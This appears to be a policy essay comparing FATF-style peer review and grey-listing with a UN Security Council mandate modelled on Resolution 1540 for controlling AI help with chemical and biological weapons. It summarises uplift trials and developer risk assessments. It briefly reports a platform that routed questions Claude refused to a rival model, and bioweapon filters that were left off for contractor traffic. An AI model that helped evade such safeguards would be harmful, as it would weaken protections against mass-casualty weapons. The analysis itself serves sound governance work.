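# FATF-style peer review and grey-listing compared with a Security Council mandate for controls on AI-enabled weapons misuse

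## Two ways to get governments to control the use of AI for weapons

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that writes rules against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. The rules are not legally binding, but FATF sends experts from other countries to grade how well each country follows them, and it publishes the names of countries that fall short. The United Nations Security Council can instead impose a legal duty on every member state under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It did this in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. Both arrangements address problems in which one country's weak controls can undo the work of many others. The use of AI to make these weapons is a newer problem of the same kind, and either arrangement could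 serve as a model for controlling it.

### How much AI helps someone make a weapon

The concern is that a capable AI model could substitute for training that most people lack. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, assesses this before each release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, applies two thresholds. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as meeting this threshold, though it says this is hard to establish with confidence, and it rates the catastrophic risk that remains with safeguards in place as "low, but still not negligible". A model meets the higher threshold if it can replace the few specialists whom even a well-funded team would need for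 a novel weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not, because testers found that it offered few new ideas, produced over-optimistic plans and made order-of-magnitude errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the equivalent document for the model's November successor and reports modest gains and the same verdict.

In controlled trials, AI has clearly helped novices more with planning and computer-based work than with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the leading models of the day with safety filters off, and the rest had the ordinary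 internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. These numbers are too small to rule out either a doubling of the success rate or a steep fall. The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices did computer-based work instead, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But the two 2026 trials used models from mid-2025, several generations behind those now on sale, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*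 (2026) cites work in which current models accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from purchased DNA.

Evidence of real use is thinner, and it involves working scientists rather than lone terrorists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of worrying biological research, most of it state-supported, by scientists whom the company does not accuse of meaning harm. One involved plans to make bird flu better adapted to mammals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley, is cautious too. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full control of its content. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks,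 and Safeguards*, notes substantial uncertainty about how far AI raises the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to producing a weapon. The case for acting now therefore rests on where the risk is heading and on how bad a single successful attack would be.

### Four controls a government could adopt

A government that wanted to contain this risk would take on roughly four duties, the four AI controls for short.

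It would make using an AI model to develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon a crime in itself. Many countries have to do this because police can arrest a person only if a law covers what that person did. Companies can do little more than close accounts. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that let virologists use Claude from countries where the company offers no service, and the operators were back within days.

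It would also test powerful models for weapons risk before release. Many countries need to take part, because people everywhere can use a model released in the country with the weakest requirements. Such releases can also affect how careful developers judge their own models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's new model helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection used it as only one input to its assessment. One difficulty with this comparison is that a new release appears to add less harm when a rival's model already provides more help.

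Testing matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall them after release. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models works as a safeguard, but that further training by a user may undo it. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the report that Bengio chaired, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards.

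The third duty would require cloud providers and firms that make DNA to order to check who is buying and for what purpose. Otherwise, a buyer turned away in one country can place the same order in another. Model developers already face this problem. Anthropic offers the version with looser biology safeguards only to organisations that apply through a verification programme (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But the platform that served the virologists passed the questions Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.

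Last, a government would make developers secure their models and report incidents. A thief can run a stolen model from any country, and a safeguard that fails in one country may expose people in every other country. Without required reports, outsiders may learn of a failure late. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with bioweapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in August 2026.

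### The FATF and Resolution 1540

The G7 group of rich democracies founded the FATF in 1989. Its standards are soft law, meaning rules that states agree to follow without a legal obligation to do so. Experts from other countries and bodies review one country at a time in a mutual evaluation. A country with serious weaknesses that agrees to fix them can be placed on the public grey list, under increased monitoring. The black list is for high-risk countries, against which the FATF calls for extra checks or countermeasures. The FATF cannot fine anyone. According to the theory of market enforcement, listing hurts a country because banks and investors may withdraw their business without any government ordering them to.

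The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 after the exposure of the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology abroad. The Council used its Chapter VII powers, so every UN member immediately had a duty to pass and enforce national controls, including members that had no part in the decision. A treaty would have bound only the states that chose to join it. A Council committee monitors how states carry out the resolution, but it does not publicly rank them or list those that fall behind, and a state that does very little faces no routine penalty. The Council could still punish such a state, but only through a new decision, which any of its five permanent members can veto.

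### Binding rules, costly rules and rules that officials apply

A rule is legally binding if a state or company breaks the law by ignoring it. Both binding and voluntary rules can exist with or without consequences for ignoring them, and AI regulation already includes two of these four combinations. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the European Union's AI Act is binding and carries fines, while the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, adopted in 2021 by all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, remains voluntary.

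| | Ignoring it has a regular cost | Ignoring it has no regular cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | EU AI Act: fines | Resolution 1540: no routine penalty for inaction |
| **Not legally binding** | FATF standards: public listing, and whatever banks and investors then do | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI: no penalty |

Two entries in the table need qualification. The AI Act's fines fall on companies, which a public authority can fine if they do business in its territory, but no comparable authority exists over governments in general. The FATF's place in the table is provisional because listing certainly brings publicity and closer monitoring, but evidence is needed to establish whether it also costs a country money. Much of the case for copying the FATF depends on whether it does.

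The FATF grades countries separately on technical compliance, which is whether the required laws and powers exist, and effectiveness, which is whether they produce results. A country can do well on the first and badly on the second if, for example, it makes money laundering a crime but never prosecutes anyone.

The gap between passing a law and applying it could be larger for AI, because some of the controls need rare skills. A parliament can pass a model-testing law in a few weeks, but few governments could staff tests like those Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic used panels of specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence, ran a 16-hour planning exercise with five doctoral-level biologists, and compared the model with 57 human participants on the design of RNA sequences. Anthropic itself is a small, private example of the gap, since it left contractor traffic unfiltered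 for eleven months although it already had the safeguard.

### The argument in six premises

The case for preferring an FATF-style system to a Council mandate runs as follows.

1. A duty from the Security Council, alone, changes little in what governments do.
2. FATF listing gets countries to change their laws.
3. It does so because listing is costly, or because governments fear that it will be.
4. Practice follows law: countries that change their laws under this pressure go on to apply them.
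5. Governments can build comparable pressure for AI.
6. Assessors can grade whether a country complies with AI controls.

If all six premises hold, a body that reviews countries and publishes a list would get governments to do more than a Security Council resolution on AI-enabled weapons would. The first premise is about a Council duty alone, so the argument does not count against combining the two approaches by having reviewers grade how well countries meet a Council duty and attaching consequences to a bad grade.

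The case for copying the FATF assumes that listing changes what countries do, and that it works through fear of financial loss. Either assumption could be wrong. If listed countries pass laws but don't use them, an AI version of the system would produce many statutes on model testing and very little testing. If governments reform for other reasons, such as embarrassment in front of their peers, the theory of market enforcement would be weaker, but the AI proposal would be easier to carry out because it wouldn't need an equivalent of the banks. If fear of financial loss does explain the reforms, the proposal would need that equivalent. Banks already had power over countries that need to move money across borders, so the FATF did not have to create it. A new AI body would have to find a service that countries need as badly, and suppliers willing to withhold it. Advanced chips and cloud computing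 are the obvious candidates.

Grading may prove one of the harder parts, because specialists do not yet agree on how to measure the weapons risk of a single model. Anthropic plans to retire one of its tests, which covers evading DNA suppliers' checks, because it doubts that a good score means a design would work biologically. Mowshowitz agrees with the company that its November model stays below the higher threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside reviewers, urges the company to develop new tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments.

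Peer reviewers could grade a country without settling how dangerous any one model is, by checking whether it has a testing law, a competent laboratory and a record of refusing or delaying releases. This works better for some controls than for others. Reviewers can read a criminal statute, count prosecutions, and send trial orders to DNA suppliers to see which ones ask questions. But they can't judge whether a national laboratory's tests would have caught a dangerous model without some agreement on what a dangerous model is.

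## What a Security Council mandate requires and what happens when a state ignores it

UN members agree, in Article 25 of the Charter, to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council often stops short of a decision and only urges or encourages states to act, in which case a state that does nothing breaks no law. Under Chapter VII, once the Council finds a threat to peace, it can use Article 41 to order measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade or transport links with a country. Such an order needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

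The Council normally uses its Chapter VII powers against one country or in one conflict. With Resolution 1540 it used them to order every country to pass laws, much as it had in 2001 when it ordered all states to freeze terrorists' assets.

### What states must do

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) sets out the duties in its first three numbered paragraphs, where the Council "decides" what all states shall do. Paragraph 1 forbids states to support any non-state actor that tries to get or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 2 requires states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using these weapons. The laws must also cover people who attempt, assist or finance any of these acts.

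Paragraph 3 covers the weapons and the materials, equipment and technology that go into them. States must account for these items, secure them, protect them physically and police their borders against smugglers and brokers. They must also control exports, including goods that only pass through the country, and punish people who break the export rules. The export controls must also cover whoever finances or transports a shipment, and its end user.

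Someone who used an AI model to develop a biological weapon would already break any law that satisfied paragraph 2, because the ban does not depend on the method. But the text does not mention testing models, screening the customers of cloud providers or reporting incidents at AI companies, so a mandate for those controls would probably need new wording.

The Council did not define how good a law has to be. Paragraphs 2 and 3 of Resolution 1540 use the phrase "appropriate effective" five times. Countries differ over what is appropriate, according to *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center, an American think tank. A country with no law at all is plainly in breach, but one with a weak law can argue that it complies.

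The Council also set no date by which the laws had to be in place. The only deadline for states is for a first report, and the wording is softer there, as paragraph 4 "calls upon" them to submit it within six months. The remaining paragraphs invite richer states to offer help, encourage all states to draw up lists of controlled goods, and provide that the resolution does not override existing weapons treaties.

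### What the Committee does with a report

Paragraph 4 also created the 1540 Committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit. A Group of Experts, which the Council formalized in 2011, does most of its detailed work.

The 1540 Committee's review begins with the state's own report. The experts enter the report into a matrix, a long form with a field for each element of the resolution, and fill gaps from other official government information, including what the state has told other international bodies. The state then sees the draft and can comment or add to it. Once the state agrees with the contents, the Committee approves the matrix and, with the state's consent, posts it on the Committee's website. The Committee's *1540 Matrices* explains the entries that the experts can make in certain fields.

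| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | The Committee considers that the state has taken steps, or the state has cited a law or official practice as evidence of them |
| ? | What the state cited may be incomplete or not directly relevant |
| NA | The field does not apply, because the state has specified in a binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities |
| Blank | The Committee has too little information to enter an X or a ? |

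The 1540 Committee warns that an X in a state's matrix does not mean the state has met its obligation in that field, and that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance. A country that bans biological weapons in its penal code can have an X even if its police have never heard of the ban. A blank is also inconclusive, because a country with good controls but poor record-keeping will look much like a country with no controls.

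The experts have few ways to find out more. Experts on the Council's other committees can approach a state on their own initiative, but the Stimson Center points out that the 1540 experts have no agreed mandate to do so. They may visit when a state invites them. They are not allowed to tell a particular state how best to carry out the resolution, and the Committee has never developed a method for identifying the most dangerous gaps. A government with many gaps to fix therefore tends to start with whatever it already cares about or whatever a donor will pay for.

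States can also ask for a peer review. Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan held one together in 2017, and the Philippines and Singapore held two exercises in 2024. These reviews have little in common with the FATF's mutual evaluations, because a country that would do badly can choose not to ask for one.

A state that wants help files a request, and the Committee tries to match it with a government or organisation that can help. Colombia, Iraq, Madagascar and Tajikistan made new requests in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs. The first three also updated requests from the year before, which suggests that the matching had not yet met their needs. The Committee revised the procedure in November 2024.

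### What happens to a state that does little

Very little happens, because the Committee has no grades or list with which to embarrass a state, and no penalty follows automatically.

The clearest test of what happens when a state ignores a mandate is the group of states that have never sent a first report. The deadline under the resolution passed in October 2004, but UNODA records that eight of the UN's 193 members had still not reported by the end of 2024. The number was the same in March 2026, when *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, said the Committee was contacting these states to offer assistance.

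The mandate is still enforceable in law. The Council stated in paragraph 11 that it intended to monitor the resolution closely and take further decisions if needed. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), it added that cases of non-compliance with non-proliferation obligations shall come before it, and that it will determine whether each one threatens international peace. The UN Security Council (2016) later recalled that member states shall inform it immediately of any violation of Resolution 1540. Once someone reports a violation, the Council can determine that it amounts to a threat, and its members can then vote on sanctions under Article 41.

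The Council appears never to have imposed sanctions on a state merely because it lacked the required laws. Its best-known weapons sanctions, on North Korea and Iran, responded to those governments' own nuclear programmes. A missing export-control law is hard to present as a threat to world peace, and it is harder still to single out one country when dozens have similar gaps. A government deciding whether to spend scarce parliamentary time on Resolution 1540 can therefore reasonably treat the chance of sanctions as zero.

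Whether a penalty would help depends on why states fall behind, and many say they lack the means. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes a 2007 Council debate in which five countries, including Pakistan and Peru, said small states can struggle to produce the reports, and New Zealand made a similar plea on behalf of the Pacific islands. The Stimson Center cites a survey of the officials whom governments name as contact points for the resolution. It reached 105 of the 123 states that had such an official in 2020, and 34 replied. Many of those who replied had trouble with reporting and were unsure of their role. They were probably among the more engaged officials, so the true position may be worse.

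Lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation, though. By the end of 2024, 124 states had sent at least one report after their first, while 61 had reported once and then stopped. During 2024, only Saudi Arabia sent the Committee additional information on what it had done. Many of the governments that sent nothing must be able to write a report. Some may have nothing new to report, and updates are voluntary, but low priority is at least as good an explanation as low capacity. Public pressure could plausibly move a government that has the staff but doesn't bother, though it would do much less for one with three people covering every weapons treaty.

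### How far states have got

On paper, the resolution has reached almost every state. UNODA counted 538 national reports from 185 states by the end of 2024. The number of states with a contact point rose from 123 in 2020 to 155 at the end of 2024 and 157 by March 2026. Only 39 states had adopted voluntary action plans setting out their next steps by the end of 2024.

These figures count documents and officials. For laws and controls, the Committee relies on periodic reviews of all the matrices. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) gives the main result of the 2016 review as a 7% rise over five years in the measures recorded worldwide. Progress differed significantly between legal bans on non-state actors and export controls, between nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and between regions, so the average is a poor guide to any one category or region.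 The United Nations reported that the review also found an increase in legally binding measures.

A rise of 7% in five years is slow for a binding duty, and some of it may reflect better record-keeping. The Committee and its experts reviewed the matrices of all 193 member states between 2014 and 2016, according to the United Nations' *CR June Consultation Background Paper*. If they found a law from the 1990s that earlier experts had missed, it could appear as a new measure. The Committee had also approved a revised form in 2013, partly to cut the number of fields, which makes comparison with earlier years harder.

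Any such rise is hard to attribute to the resolution because the Council bound every state on the same day, leaving no unbound states for comparison. Many governments would have passed some of these laws anyway. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, already required its members to prohibit chemical weapons in their own law, and the Council acknowledged in the preamble to Resolution 1540 that most states had treaty obligations of this kind. A single global percentage doesn't separate measures that treaties already covered from those that no treaty required before 2004, so a fairer test would compare the two groups. If the mandate made a difference, the measures that no treaty had required should have spread faster after the resolution.

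When the Council renewed the Committee's mandate in 2022, it repeated that many states still needed help to carry out the resolution. The Committee must complete its next comprehensive review by December 2027, and in December 2025 it adopted a paper on how to conduct it.

This evidence moderately supports the premise that a Council duty alone changes little. Governments submitted reports in response to the mandate, and the number of laws has grown. The Committee's records do not establish how much, if at all, customs officers, police and laboratories changed what they do. The premise is better supported as a claim about incentives, because a government that ignores Resolution 1540 faces almost no consequences.

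### The Committee in 2026

The Council first set up the Committee for two years. Its present term runs until 30 November 2032, but the Committee has had trouble functioning.

For most of 2026 it had no chair. Council members negotiate the chairs of all their committees as a package, and the talks stalled over Iran. Western members say the UN's old sanctions on Iran came back into force in 2025 under a clause of the 2015 nuclear deal. Russia and China reject this and will not accept a package that includes a chair for the Iran sanctions committee, while France, the UK and the US have insisted on including one. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes an attempted compromise to appoint the Iran chair separately. Most members agreed, but Russia and China were uncomfortable because it meant holding a meeting of a committee they do not recognise.

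Between January 2025 and August 2026, the 1540 Committee spent more time without a chair than with one, for reasons unrelated to terrorists or their weapons. In 2025, Council members did not agree on chairs until 29 May. The 2026 deadlock had lasted eight months when the elected members complained publicly in August (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). The underlying quarrel continued in September, when Russia and China vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor the Iran sanctions (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

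In the meantime, whichever country holds the Council's monthly presidency fills in. The UK submitted the 1540 Committee's annual work programme in February, and the US briefed the Council on its work in March. But presidents carry out only selected, urgent tasks, partly because they are busy and partly, Security Council Report notes, because some members think that business as usual would take away the pressure to reach a deal. A president who hands over after a month also has little chance to follow up on problems or learn the subject, as a chair would.

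The experts are also short-handed, with six people for nine posts in March 2026. Any one member of the Committee can block their proposals under a no-objection procedure. The US wants the Committee to supervise them less closely, while Russia wants them under strict direction. According to Security Council Report, the US complained in November 2025 that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings.

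The Committee does produce guidance, but slowly. In 2011 the Council asked it to consider preparing a technical guide that states could use to carry out the resolution. UNODA (2026) lists the first one, a voluntary guide to national export controls, as a milestone in its June newsletter, about fifteen years after the request. Guidance on AI controls that took this long would describe models that nobody uses any more.

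### The case for a mandate

The mandate is still valuable, mainly because it bound every state quickly. The US circulated a draft of Resolution 1540 among the permanent members in December 2003, and by the end of April 2004 every country had the same minimum duties. Treaties take much longer, and voluntary clubs leave countries out. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the US launched in 2003 so that countries could cooperate to stop suspect shipments, was open by invitation only, and many states stayed outside. The Stimson Center describes the weapons treaties of the time as a patchwork with different members and provisions. Covering every state at once is useful against a danger that moves to the weakest jurisdiction, whether it is a nuclear smuggler or a customer whom a DNA supplier has turned away.

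A mandate also helps officials who want to regulate exports or laboratories. Their colleagues often ask why their country should bother, and after 2004 the officials could answer that the law required it. The duty to report helps them too, because foreign, trade, finance and health ministries each hold part of the information and have to talk to one another to write the report. The Stimson Center counts this coordination as an important side benefit.

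A resolution gives donors something to organise assistance around. In June 2024, for example, UNODA and a regional body held a workshop in Quito to assess where Ecuador stood and what it should do first, and Ecuador submitted its action plan in December. Elsewhere, lawyers and students working through a Stimson project have drafted prototype legislation for free, mainly for Caribbean countries. Germany has held conferences since 2011 to explain the rules to industry. Some of this would have happened without a resolution, but a binding text gives foreign advisers a reason for being involved that does not sound like interference.

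The duties in paragraphs 1 to 3 do not expire, and they bind states whether or not the Committee has a current term, a chair and staff to monitor compliance. A prosecutor in a country that passed a good law in 2008 can still use it.

One weakness in the case is that fifteen governments wrote the resolution's rules for everyone else. India objected at the time to the Council's taking on "new and wider powers of legislation" and asked who would monitor the monitors. Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role in 2007, and Cuba complained of deliberately ambiguous provisions. Indonesia, Cuba, Iran and South Africa also worried that efforts to stop the spread of weapons were drawing attention away from disarmament. These objections matter because a mandate without penalties depends on governments' goodwill, which is weaker when they think the rule is illegitimate.

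The drafters dealt with part of the opposition by adding language about working through regional and international organisations. They also left out sanctions, and the resolution passed unanimously. It is hard to know whether a tougher text would have passed, but the mildness that makes Resolution 1540 easy to ignore may have been one of the concessions needed to win every Council member's vote. A Council mandate on AI would require the same compromise, and the countries that build the most capable models hold several of the vetoes.

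## How the Financial Action Task Force reviews and lists countries

The FATF has most of the tools that the 1540 Committee lacks, but it uses them slowly. Its reviewers visited South Africa in 2019, and the country went on the grey list in 2023 and came off in 2025.

### The rules and who applies them

The standards consist of 40 Recommendations. The FATF wrote the original set in 1990 to combat the laundering of drug money, added rules on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and added proliferation financing in its last full rewrite in 2012. The Recommendations cover both governments' own work, such as assessing where their country is most exposed to dirty money, and what governments must require of banks and other businesses. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a guide for companies, lists the main Recommendations. Banks must identify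 their customers and refuse anonymous accounts (Recommendation 10), keep transaction records for at least five years (11) and report suspicious transactions (20). Recommendations 6 and 7 cover freezing assets under Security Council sanctions, so the FATF and Security Council systems overlap there.

A reviewer can check whether a law makes banks keep records for five years much more easily than whether it is "appropriate effective", the phrase in Resolution 1540. Some Recommendations are less specific than the one on records, but the FATF has also written long interpretive notes and published a methodology that assessors use to grade countries' compliance with each one.

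The FATF has 38 member countries and territories, plus two regional organisations. It suspended Russia in February 2023, and the suspension still stood in June 2026 (FATF, 2026). Members meet in a plenary every February, June and October, where they decide by consensus. No single member has a formal veto like those in the Security Council, but a group of members can block a decision by holding out.

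Most countries are not FATF members but belong to one of nine regional bodies, which apply the same Recommendations and review their own members in much the same way. Together, the FATF and these bodies cover more than 200 jurisdictions, including territories such as the British Virgin Islands. The regional bodies also follow the FATF's lead on procedure. For example, ESAAMLG, the body for eastern and southern Africa, revised its review procedures to match changes the FATF made in 2022 (ESAAMLG, 2025).

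The regional bodies do much of the reviewing, but the FATF decides which countries to list. Kenya and Nepal are on the grey list although neither is a FATF member. Their regional bodies attend the plenary, and the FATF has begun to invite a few non-members, including Jamaica, Kenya and Nigeria, as guests. The FATF could still face a complaint like India's about Resolution 1540, that a small group of governments writes the rules for everyone else.

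### A mutual evaluation from start to finish

The plenary decides the order in which countries are reviewed. Under the FATF's (2024) procedures for the current round, the main factor is the time since a country's last evaluation, ideally between five and eleven years, followed by its level of risk and the size of its economy and financial sector. The plenary can normally discuss only two or three reports at each meeting, which limits the pace of reviews. The country and the FATF's secretariat agree on a timetable at least 18 months before the plenary that will discuss the report.

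The country first assesses itself. At least seven months before the assessors visit, it submits a description of its laws, institutions, financial sector and main risks. Officials then present their view of those risks to the assessors in person or by video. Meanwhile, the secretariat asks other governments how well the country cooperates with them, for example when they request evidence or ask it to trace a bank account. The country sees all of this feedback and can reply.

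An assessment team usually has five or six experts, with at least one each from law, finance and law enforcement. Most are civil servants on loan from other members. They compare the country's laws with the Recommendations and decide what to concentrate on during the visit. A country with a large casino industry might get more questions about casinos and fewer about insurance. Three outside reviewers, none from the assessors' countries, check whether this focus is reasonable.

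The visit normally lasts about two weeks. Assessors meet ministries, police, prosecutors and financial supervisors, along with compliance staff from a sample of banks, casinos, estate agents, law firms and crypto companies. They ask for statistics and real cases. Assessors do not count a law that is still before parliament when the visit ends, so governments have a strong reason to hurry legislation through beforehand.

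The team then writes a draft and revises it after the country comments, and the outside reviewers look at it again. The team and the country meet to narrow their disagreements. Delegates from other governments debate any remaining disputes at the plenary, where they can change a grade. A country that wants a better grade has to persuade these delegates, several of whose own governments will soon be reviewed. This is a weakness because governments have reasons to go easy on one another, although they also have reasons to object if a rival is graded too generously.

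The FATF publishes a report about two or three months after the plenary adopts it, once the wider network has checked its quality and consistency. For example, the plenary adopted the reports on Belgium and Malaysia in October 2025, and the FATF published them in December.

A country gains little by stalling. If it misses its deadlines, the FATF's president can write to the responsible minister, and if the plenary cannot postpone the report, the assessment team finishes it with the information it has. The country has to demonstrate that its system works, so missing evidence tends to lower its grade, whereas it would only leave a blank in the 1540 Committee's matrix.

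These reviews need many skilled people. Every member has to supply a minimum number of assessors and reviewers, and any member that has not done so by June 2031, when the round ends, will have to pay a charge. The team the FATF sends to a single country is about as large as the 1540 Committee's whole group of experts.

### The two sets of grades

Each country gets up to 40 grades for technical compliance, one for each Recommendation that applies to it. It gets another 11 for effectiveness, one for each result that a working system should produce, such as prosecuting money launderers, confiscating their profits and stopping terrorists from raising funds. The FATF does not combine the grades into an overall mark.

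| Technical compliance | Meaning | Effectiveness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | No shortcomings | High | The country achieves the result to a very large extent and needs minor improvements |
| Largely compliant | Minor shortcomings | Substantial | It achieves the result to a large extent and needs moderate improvements |
| Partially compliant | Moderate shortcomings | Moderate | It achieves the result to some extent and needs major improvements |
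| Non-compliant | Major shortcomings | Low | It achieves the result barely or not at all and needs fundamental improvements |

A country with a "moderate" grade needs major improvements, even though the word sounds like a pass. Enough of these grades can help put the country on the grey list.

Effectiveness is harder to judge than technical compliance. Assessors can settle most questions about a law by reading it, but whether a country prosecutes enough money launderers depends on how much laundering takes place there, which nobody knows. Assessors therefore compare the number and type of cases with the country's risks. A country where most dirty money comes from corruption will get a poor grade if all its laundering convictions involve small-time drug dealers, even if the number of convictions is reasonably high.

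### What changed with Belgium and Malaysia

The FATF introduced the effectiveness grades in its fourth round of evaluations, which began in 2014. The round ended in October 2024, when the plenary approved the last two reports, on Argentina and Oman (Regulation Tomorrow, *FATF outcomes of plenary on 23-25 October 2024*, 2024). Belgium and Malaysia were the first countries evaluated in the fifth round. The FATF adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026 (FATF, 2026) and on Canada and Türkiye in June. The United States, China, Mexico and Saudi Arabia were due for visits in 2026, and the United Kingdom is due for one in 2027.

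The FATF (2022) plans to finish the new round of reviews in six years, compared with an average of ten for earlier rounds. Even six years would be slow for AI. A country graded in late 2020 would only now be due for its next review, and its grades would predate the release of ChatGPT.

Assessors spend less time on laws that have not changed, which leaves more time to examine results. They treat the legal review as a continuation of the follow-up to the previous evaluation and look mainly at Recommendations where the country's law or the FATF's standard has changed.

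The biggest change comes after the report, when each country that needs one now receives a roadmap of Key Recommended Actions, a short list of the most important fixes. The country has three years to carry them out. According to the FATF (2022), a country that misses the deadline automatically faces a range of measures, which may include a public statement of concern. In the fourth round, countries often had to guess what would satisfy their reviewers. AML Intelligence (2022), a trade publication, called the lack of direction "a major Achilles' heel for many countries".

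The three-year roadmap applies to countries that score too well to be grey-listed but still have serious deficiencies. It gives the FATF a way to put pressure on Belgium or Canada, where the threat of listing alone might not be enough.

### How a country gets onto the grey list

The FATF normally considers listing a country only if the country's grades are bad enough and its financial sector is important enough for the FATF to give it priority.

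On grades, the rule in the fourth round was that any one of the following would send a country to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF's committee for problem cases:

- partially compliant or non-compliant on 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations;
- partially compliant or non-compliant on three or more of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorists' assets, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions;
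- low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 effectiveness results, with at least two of them low;
- low on six or more of the 11.

A country could also end up there if it refused to join a regional body or let its report be published, or if a member or regional body nominated it over a specific threat. When the FATF prepared the current round, its members rejected a proposal to bring in more countries by lowering the threshold.

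The FATF tightened the condition on importance in October 2024, after years of complaints that the list was full of poor countries. Under the new criteria (FATF, 2024), a country with bad enough grades gets priority if it is an FATF member, if the World Bank lists it as high-income and it has more than two banks, or if its financial sector holds more than $10 billion, up from $5 billion previously. Countries that the UN classes as least developed are exempt unless the FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk.

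The FATF expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list over the new round. That seems right for money laundering, because little of the world's dirty money can pass through a country with a tiny financial sector. The rule would not carry over to AI, since such a country can still host a data centre or a DNA supplier. Tom Keatinge of the British think tank RUSI welcomed the attention to risk but wanted higher standards for the international financial centres that continue to handle illicit money, according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024).

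Countries that meet both conditions first get an observation period, usually one year, to fix as much as they can. A least developed country may get two years. Experts from the FATF and the regional bodies then report on each country's progress, and the plenary decides whether the remaining problems are serious enough to list the country.

In practice, the gap between report and listing is longer than a year. The FATF listed Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq and Kuwait in 2026, 17 to 20 months after their reports were adopted. According to the FATF (2026), Kuwait had by then made significant progress on "the vast majority" of its report's recommendations. It was still listed with three items to complete, while Bosnia and Herzegovina had nine.

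A country on the grey list has, at least formally, agreed to be listed. Its government, usually through a minister, makes what the FATF calls a high-level political commitment to carry out an action plan by set dates. A government that refused would risk being put on the black list.

### Getting off the list

Each action plan covers the faults that remained after the observation period. Many items require results, so a country cannot meet them by passing a law. Bolivia, for instance, has to increase money-laundering investigations and prosecutions, and Laos has to improve its supervision of casinos.

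Progress reports go to a group of experts whose co-chairs come from the FATF and a regional body, and then to the plenary. Countries that face no immediate deadline can skip a meeting, as Kuwait and Papua New Guinea did in June 2026. When the plenary judges that a country has substantially completed its plan, it sends a team to confirm that the reforms have started, that officials are keeping them up and that the government still supports them. If the visit goes well, the next plenary usually takes the country off the list.

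Monaco completed this process in a little over two years. It joined the list in June 2024, the FATF judged its plan substantially complete in June 2026, and the plenary removed it on 30 October. Its reforms included more staff for its financial intelligence unit, tougher penalties for businesses that break the rules, and more seizures of suspected criminal property. But Monaco stayed on the European Union's separate list of high-risk countries, which only the EU can change (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*).

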